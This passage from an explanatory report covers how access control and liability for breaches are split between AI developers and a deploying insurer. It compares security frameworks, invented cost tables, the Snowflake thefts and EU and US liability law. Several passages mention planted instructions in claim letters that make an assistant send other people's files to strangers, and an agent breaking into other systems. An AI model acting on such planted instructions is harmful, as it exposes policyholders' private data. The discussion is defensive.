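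This division works only if someone has recorded who chose the level of autonomy. CoSAI recommends that organisations document the level of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter. The insurer would be wise to start doing this at L2, so that it has a record if someone later removes the approval step.

CoSAI also expects more evidence as autonomy increases. At L2, a deployer needs proof that the approval step works, and at L2 and L3 it should test human override every quarter. At L4 and L5, it should test the kill switch every month or after each deployment. For the claims assistant, the L2 proof could be a saved test in which the payment system refuses a payment that no handler has approved.

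### Where the AI Controls Matrix differs

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) contains 243 controls in 18 subject areas. It defines five roles: the model provider, the cloud provider, the application provider, the customer, and a company that supplies a platform for connecting models to business systems. For access control, the Alliance often assigns the same control to every role and then explains what each should do. This approach is closer to ETSI's than to CoSAI's, but much more detailed.

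For example, every party has to keep an inventory of the people, programs and keys that have access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* includes "Third-party identities with access to model APIs" in the model provider's inventory, so the model provider is directly involved in identity management, which conflicts with CoSAI's label. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells customers to list their users, their administrators and the groups whose members get access to AI features.

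The insurer needs both lists to trace a suspicious request from a key to a handler. The Cloud Security Alliance's version suits the API route better than CoSAI's "Not Involved", but it cannot work for an open-weight model because the developer cannot list everyone who has a copy.

The Cloud Security Alliance also gives customers a say over access by the supplier's own staff. For high-risk roles that the two companies have agreed on, such as engineers who can read customer data, the supplier should say what the access is for, limit how long it lasts and ask the customer to approve it. The supplier should record all of this in a log the customer can see. ETSI requires much less. The developer has to tell the deployer how it will use, access and store data, including whether its employees may review it, and the deployer has to tell users.

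Approval is a valuable protection for an insurer that sends medical letters to another company. It is less practical for changes to models already in use, which are also on the Cloud Security Alliance's list. The insurer could reasonably approve changes to a model that the developer had retrained on the insurer's old claims. But a developer can't wait for thousands of customers to approve a new version of a model they all share. Advance notice and some time on the old version would be more realistic.

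The customer guidelines also cover departures more thoroughly. The Cloud Security Alliance tells customers to work with their personnel department and suppliers to confirm that former staff and contractors have lost access to every supplier's portal. Closing the account of the handler who resigned on Friday would meet only part of this guidance. If an engineer left the same day, the insurer would also have to remove that engineer's login to the developer's website, where customers create and revoke API keys.

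### Who wrote the frameworks

CoSAI lists Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco among the contributors to its framework. Companies that develop models therefore helped write a document that leaves model providers out of access management. The framework also makes those companies accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, a responsibility some vendors have refused, so it isn't simply self-serving. CoSAI promises faster responses from vendors but gives no data showing that its rule produces them.

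ETSI developed its standard with more government input, working with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also consulted standards bodies from more than 30 European countries. This wide consultation may explain why so many provisions bind both parties, since it is easier to agree on giving both a duty than on which one should have it.

### The insurer's completed split

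The table below combines the three frameworks for the API route, where the insurer writes the application and the developer hosts the model. It keeps CoSAI's rule that one party should be accountable for each component, but splits components where the two companies control different systems.

| Access decision | Who acts | Who answers | Evidence | What must be handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Developer checks API keys; insurer signs in handlers and closes accounts | Developer for the key check; insurer for its staff and for guarding its keys | Developer's outside audit report; insurer's account list, matched against its staff list | Incident notice, in both directions, when either finds a stolen key |
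| What they may do | Insurer sets roles and payment limits | Insurer | Saved test in which the payment system refuses an amount above a handler's limit | Nothing beyond the developer's usage rules |
| Who may change the model or its instructions | Developer releases and retires versions; insurer edits the system prompt and tests new versions | Developer for the versions it releases; insurer for its prompt and for moving to a new version | Record of prompt changes; insurer's test results for each version | Notice of version changes, with a chance to test them first |
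| What the model may reach | Insurer grants permissions on files and tools | Insurer | List of the assistant's permissions, with a reason for each; saved test in which the search withholds a forbidden file | Known weaknesses, including how often planted instructions succeed |
| Who sees the logs | Each company controls its own logs | Each company for its own logs | Record of who has opened the logs | Developer's logs of the insurer's requests, and of any staff who read them |
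| Who can withdraw access | Insurer closes accounts, revokes keys or stops the application; developer suspends the insurer or retires a version | Insurer for stopping its own use; developer for enforcing revocations and for its own suspensions | Timed test showing how quickly a revoked key stops working | Notice of a suspension or retirement, with the reason |

An outside audit report can give the insurer some assurance about systems it cannot inspect. CoSAI expects platform providers to supply a SOC 2 Type II report (an independent auditor's report on tests of a company's controls over a period of time) and a summary of hired testers' attempts to break in. It expects model providers to supply their documentation and the results of simulated attacks. None of this shows whether the insurer has set its own permissions correctly, so the insurer has to produce that evidence itself.

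### Which rows need a contract clause

Five of the six rows need a clause because the insurer depends on information or action from the developer. The row on what handlers may do doesn't need one, because the insurer can set and test those limits without the developer's help.

**Incident notice.** ETSI requires both companies to write and test incident plans, and recommends that they support users during an incident and put the arrangements in their contracts with users. It does not expressly require a developer to tell a deployer about a break-in, but the other two frameworks address this more directly. CoSAI makes incident notification part of the platform provider's role, and the Cloud Security Alliance includes incident communication among the terms that every service agreement must contain. The insurer's clause should set a deadline in hours, require the developer to identify the affected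 keys, dates and data, and require the insurer to report its own leaked keys. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests rehearsing a supplier's notice as a tabletop exercise, which would show whether the insurer's staff read notices sent at weekends.

**Version changes.** ETSI requires the developer to notify deployers of security updates, and recommends versioned APIs, which let a customer request a particular model version. Before the insurer switches versions, it has to re-evaluate the model and tell its handlers about the change. ETSI also recommends that deployers be able to return to a version they know works. The insurer can do that only if the developer keeps the old version running, so the contract should guarantee a period when both versions are available. The clause should also cover the developer's filters, because Anthropic's hacking filter made its system more vulnerable to planted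 instructions.

**Known weaknesses.** ETSI recommends that a developer who cannot resolve a threat describe the risk, its possible effects and what the deployer can do about it. The insurer should ask specifically for the results of attacks made through documents, because a dishonest claimant would use that route. It should also ask for updates as attackers develop new methods.

The insurer's duty to keep logs gives it no right to see the developer's. A clause should specify how long the developer keeps the insurer's requests, who may read them and how quickly it will supply the records for a particular key. The records should identify the exact version of the model so the insurer can tell whether a bad payment followed an update. The Cloud Security Alliance already tells model providers to give each version a unique identifier and share it with customers.

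The developer needs to be able to suspend a dangerous customer's access immediately, so the insurer should not ask for advance notice in every case. It can ask for a reason, a person to contact and a quick review if it thinks the suspension was a mistake. It can reasonably expect months of notice before the planned retirement of a model version.

These clauses assign responsibilities but don't specify who pays when someone fails to meet them. CoSAI advises organisations to include remedies in their contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance tells customers to negotiate financial remedies, insurance and promises to cover their losses.

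If the insurer bought a finished application instead, its contract would be with the supplier, which would need matching promises from the model's developer. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to examine how the supplier checks its own suppliers and to look at samples of the evidence, rather than assess every company in the chain themselves.

All of this assumes the customer can negotiate. The Cloud Security Alliance describes its required terms as "mutually-agreed", but a six-person broker will usually have to accept a developer's standard terms or go elsewhere. A developer may refuse to promise details of new weaknesses even to a large insurer. Either customer can still keep its own logs, request a fixed version where the developer offers one, and plan for working without the assistant. If the developer won't disclose how often planted instructions succeed, the customer can also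 keep the assistant away from its payment system.

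## Who should answer for a breach that either party could have prevented?

A contract can specify which company does each job, but deciding who should pay is harder when a breach has more than one cause. Suppose the insurer buys its claims assistant as a finished application from the model's developer. A thief signs in with a handler's stolen password and copies thousands of claim files. The developer could have required a second proof of identity from every user, and the insurer could have limited how many files one handler's account could open. Each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented most of the harm.

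### Three principles

One answer is that responsibility should follow control. Blaming a company for something it could not change seems unfair and does little good, because the company cannot act on the blame. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, quote an expert who applies this principle to leaks of private data. The expert holds the deployer primarily responsible because it chooses the suppliers, sets the access controls, decides how long to keep data and makes promises to users. Developers and hosts have to supply safe defaults, but they don't control what the deployer sends them.

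The problem with this principle is that a company can reduce its responsibility by giving up control. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer see or stop misuse, so it would answer for less. One remedy is to judge the developer by the control it had just before the release. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, takes this approach in a template bill for US states. The bill would make a developer that releases open weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from them for five years after the release.

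A second principle puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making that party pay for breaches gives it a reason to take the precaution, which lowers total spending on breaches and prevention. But to apply the principle, a court needs to know what each precaution would have cost, and companies rarely publish such figures.

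The third principle assigns responsibility to whoever profits or can pay. A company that earns money from a risky activity should arguably pay for the harm instead of leaving it to bystanders. The Future of Life Institute bill similarly aims to align the cost of catastrophic harm with "the parties whose activity creates the risk". Ability to pay matters because winning a lawsuit against a bankrupt company does nothing for the people whose medical files leaked, while a large company can buy insurance or spread the cost over its customers. The weakness of this principle is that it could hold a rich company liable for a breach it had no way to prevent, while excusing a careless company because it is poor.

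These principles can point to three different companies. Suppose the six-person insurance broker buys an assistant from a start-up, which runs it on a large developer's API. The start-up offers a second identity check but leaves it off by default, and a thief with a stolen password copies every client file. The broker controlled the setting for its own account. The start-up could have prevented the theft most cheaply, by turning the check on for all its customers at once. If the start-up has no money or insurance, only the model's developer can pay, although it had no part in the sign-in.

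### An invented example

Who must answer for a breach affects what each company does. To use invented figures, suppose a breach would cost a deployer $5 million and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year.

The developer can make strong sign-in the default for $1,000 a year per customer, which cuts the chance of a breach to 0.5%. A deployer that buys the same protection separately pays $15,000. Only the deployer can narrow its file permissions. That costs $10,000 a year and reduces the loss from a breach to $1 million, because the thief can reach fewer files.

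| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sign-in, as the developer's default | $1,000 | $25,000 | $26,000 |
| Sign-in, bought by the deployer | $15,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Narrower permissions | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Permissions and the developer's default | $11,000 | $5,000 | $16,000 |
| Permissions and sign-in, both bought by the deployer | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

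The lowest total cost requires a step from each company. If the deployer bears every loss, the developer gains nothing by spending its $1,000. The deployer narrows its permissions, which brings the total to $30,000. It has no reason to buy sign-in as well, because that would cost $15,000 and save exactly $15,000. Together, the two companies pay $14,000 more than they need to.

If the developer bears every loss instead, it switches on strong sign-in, but the deployer gains nothing by spending $10,000 on permissions. The archive stays open to any thief who gets in, and the total is $26,000. Making the developer pay is slightly better here than making the deployer pay, but different figures could reverse that. For example, if the deployer bore every loss and could buy sign-in for $3,000, it would take both steps itself, for a total of $18,000.

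The companies could also bargain. A deployer that bears the losses should be willing to pay up to $15,000 for a default that costs the developer $1,000, and software companies already sell stronger sign-in as part of their more expensive plans. This works for a customer that understands the risk and asks for protection, but the broker may do neither. Bargaining would be harder for a developer that bears the losses, because it could offer a discount for narrow permissions but could not easily check that the deployer kept them narrow.

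Sharing the loss can give both companies a reason to prevent a breach. Once permissions are narrow, strong sign-in reduces the expected loss by $15,000, so the developer will spend $1,000 on it if it bears more than about 7% of the loss. Once sign-in is strong, narrower permissions reduce the expected loss by $20,000, so the deployer will spend $10,000 on them if it bears more than half. With these figures, any split that gives the developer between about 7% and 50% of the loss leads both companies to take these precautions.

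A rule based on fault achieves the same result without a percentage. Suppose the developer pays for a breach only if it left strong sign-in off, and the deployer pays otherwise. The developer spends $1,000 to avoid an expected bill of at least $20,000. The deployer, which now pays for the remaining breaches, spends $10,000 to save $20,000. The rule works only if someone can prove afterwards whether the setting was on.

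Real companies would have to guess most of these numbers. The example also counts only the deployer's own costs. If policyholders lose another $3 million that neither company has to repay, both companies will spend less on security than they should.

### The Snowflake thefts

The best-known test of a missing default comes from outside AI. Snowflake runs a cloud platform where customers store and analyse large amounts of data. From April 2024, a criminal group stole data from more than 100 of them, tried to extort them and advertised the data for sale, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Snowflake learned of the activity on 23 May and disclosed it a week later.

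Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems, SecurityWeek reported. Malware had taken most of the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake, in some cases as early as 2020. According to TechTarget, at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had a history of exposed credentials. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* reports that the customers typically lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity), failed to replace old credentials regularly, or let people connect from too many networks.

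Snowflake (2024) said it had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform had caused the thefts. That fits Mandiant's findings and makes the customers responsible under the control principle. Some customers drew attention to the platform instead. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, told US regulators about unauthorised activity in a "third-party cloud database environment". People whose data was stolen sued both Snowflake and its customers, arguing that Snowflake should have required multi-factor authentication.

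Snowflake then changed its product. On 10 June 2024, it announced that it was working on a plan to require customers to use controls such as multi-factor authentication or network restrictions. In July it let administrators require multi-factor authentication for all their users. From October it made this requirement the default for people signing in to new accounts, and it later announced that it would phase out password-only sign-in for existing accounts.

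This supports the second principle, because one company could change the default for every new customer, while more than 100 customers had each failed to protect themselves. It doesn't prove that Snowflake was at fault, since a company can improve a product that was already acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) describes the incident as a case of insufficient identity and access management, which is consistent with too few customers using an optional control.

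We cannot tell from this case how many thefts the default would have prevented. Mandiant studied accounts that thieves had already entered, and an estimate would require a comparison with similar accounts that had the protection. Still, the protection requires a code from the owner's phone, which someone who has only a four-year-old password cannot supply.

The lesson applies directly when people sign in to an AI application. A supplier that leaves the second proof of identity off is in much the same position as Snowflake was, except that it can learn from Snowflake's experience. The lesson applies less well to API keys, because a program has no phone to provide a second proof. The nearest equivalent is to use keys that expire and have narrow permissions, which limit the damage but don't add a second check.

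Prompt injection is a harder case because no supplier has a setting that stops it. A supplier can limit the damage by shipping the assistant with its payment tool switched off, but the insurer bought the assistant partly to draft payments. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, any secure defaults have to come from the software that runs the model, whose makers may have had nothing to do with the model itself.

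### What 272 experts think

In the same study that recorded the comment on private data, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, scoring seven kinds of actor on each risk from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

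Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study groups together. Deployers were rated as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks, and members of the public mostly received ratings of 2 or 3. The companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low ratings.

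Security was one of the 24 risks, and 103 of the experts listed it among their specialities. The panel seems to have leaned towards holding developers responsible here too, since one dissenting expert rejected "the consensus view that Model Developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities". This expert argued that the weakness lies in the whole system rather than in the model, and that no system should be expected to secure itself, so deployers have to find and reduce the weaknesses. The expert also counted a developer that runs its own model as a service as a deployer.

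Like David C, another expert blamed the way models process every prompt alike, and expected even safeguards outside the model to fail sometimes. A reader could use this same account to blame either the developer for selling a flawed component or the deployer for relying on it without enough protection.

Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and call disagreement about responsibility "largely normative", meaning that it depends on values, such as how much weight to give a distant cause compared with a near one. More data would not resolve it. Their definition of responsibility also combines who has an obligation to act, who is capable of acting and who contributes to the harm. A developer might score 5 because it can do the most or because it ought to, and the rating would not show which.

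The survey also concerned who should address a risk, not who should pay after a particular breach. The experts did not compare the cost or effectiveness of precautions, so their answers cannot identify the cheapest one. The panel was not a representative sample, since some experts nominated themselves and 79% came from Europe or North America. The ratings also depend heavily on how roles are categorized. Snowflake supplied infrastructure, a role the experts rated fairly low, yet it could set the default that mattered.

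### Product liability in Europe

The EU has partly answered this question in its new Product Liability Directive, passed in 2024. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and it treats AI providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

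A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. When a hacker exploits a defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the hacker.

The directive also extends the manufacturer's responsibility beyond the day of sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. A developer that hosts and updates a model will usually have this control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside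 the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for it.

This follows the control principle fairly closely, but it covers little of the insurer's loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. The insurer could not use the directive to recover $5 million from the developer, and a policyholder whose psychiatric report leaked could not claim for the loss of privacy alone.

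GDPR is more useful to that policyholder because it allows claims for distress as well as financial loss. The policyholder can claim from the insurer, and also from a developer or host that processed the data and broke its own duties. If both companies are responsible, either may have to pay the full amount and then recover the other's share, so the victim does not have to wait for them to settle their dispute. This separates who compensates the victim now from who bears the cost in the end, two questions that the three principles tend to mix.

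The AI Act adds security duties but no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue careless developers and deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims between the insurer and the developer therefore depend mainly on national law and their contract.

### Proposals in the United States

Several American proposals would put more of the cost on developers. On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill to regulate the most capable models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* that the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. A discussion draft followed within weeks, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest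 AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

As described, the draft would apply most clearly to an agent that breaks into another company's systems while trying to finish a task. It applies less clearly to the stolen password, because the thief acted and the assistant did what a signed-in user asked. A planted instruction falls between the two. If a claimant's letter makes the assistant send other people's files to a stranger, the model has acted against third parties in a way neither company intended, but the insurer gave it access to those files and to email. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

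A separate proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier Senate bill, the 2025 AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI and also cover deployers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer was liable in its own right. The deployer would therefore stay in the case if the victim could not collect from the developer. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a product for their own use as a developer, so an insurer that altered its assistant enough could be both developer and deployer.

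The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills that divide liability differently. Its bill for catastrophic harm exempts deployers and makes developers strictly liable, which means they pay whether or not they were careless. Its product liability bill lets a court hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each company's share based on what it contributed to the harm. The second approach suits an ordinary data breach better because the deployer still has a reason to narrow its permissions.

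The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, not merely which boxes to tick so that a regulator cannot prove a violation. It considers the threat to innovation the best counterargument, and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is less convincing when a deployer contributed to the harm. In the invented example, the developer would pay for $20,000 of expected loss that only the deployer could have prevented, and might respond by raising prices or refusing small customers.

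### What contracts disclaim

Until such laws pass, a developer's standard terms largely determine how the two companies divide liability for a breach. Software and AI suppliers typically offer their services "as is", without promising that the services will be secure or free of errors. They exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and make the customer responsible for anything done with its credentials. They tend to cap their total liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches.

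A liability cap can remove the developer's incentive to prevent a breach. Suppose the deployer in the invented example pays the developer $60,000 a year, and the contract makes the developer liable for breaches up to that amount. Strong sign-in costs the developer $1,000 and lowers the chance of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, which saves the developer 1.5% of $60,000, or $900 a year. The developer therefore leaves it off, although the deployer would lose far more than $1,000 as a result.

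A small increase in the cap would change that decision. With a cap above about $67,000, the default would save the developer more than it costs. A modest amount of liability may therefore be enough to get a cheap precaution in place, but the deployer would still bear almost all of a $5 million loss. A deployer that cannot raise the cap could ask the developer to promise the default in the contract.

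Lawmakers can also limit how far contracts shift liability. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would void some contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to others. In the product liability bill, the stated purpose of this rule is to protect small and medium-sized businesses, the customers least able to refuse a bad clause. A complete ban would also block deals that might be reasonable, such as a large insurer accepting more of the risk in return for a lower price.

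### Who has the evidence?

All but the strictest of these rules require someone to establish what went wrong. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence for it. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the documents it retrieved or the settings that shaped the result. If the supplier has since updated the model and kept no record of the change, nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

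Piernot argues from decisions such as a refused loan and does not measure how often records are missing, but a breach raises the same difficulty. If the assistant sends a claim file to a stranger, the insurer has to explain this to the policyholder and the data protection regulator. The insurer may know which handler was signed in but not whether the developer had changed the model or a filter the night before. The developer may have that record and a good reason not to share it.

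A company could benefit from keeping poor records. Under a fault rule, if the insurer has to prove that strong sign-in was off, a developer with no record either way is better off than one whose log shows it was off. Courts can reverse this by presuming that evidence a company should have but does not produce would hurt its case. Under the EU directive, if an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply.

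The directive gives the insurer no such help against the developer, so the insurer has to rely on the log clause in its contract. A broader presumption might also encourage companies to keep everything, including copies of medical files that a thief could steal next. But much of the useful evidence is less sensitive. In the stolen-password case, a dated record of the sign-in setting would show whether the developer had left it off, and the archive's permission list for that day would show how many files the insurer had left open to a single handler.
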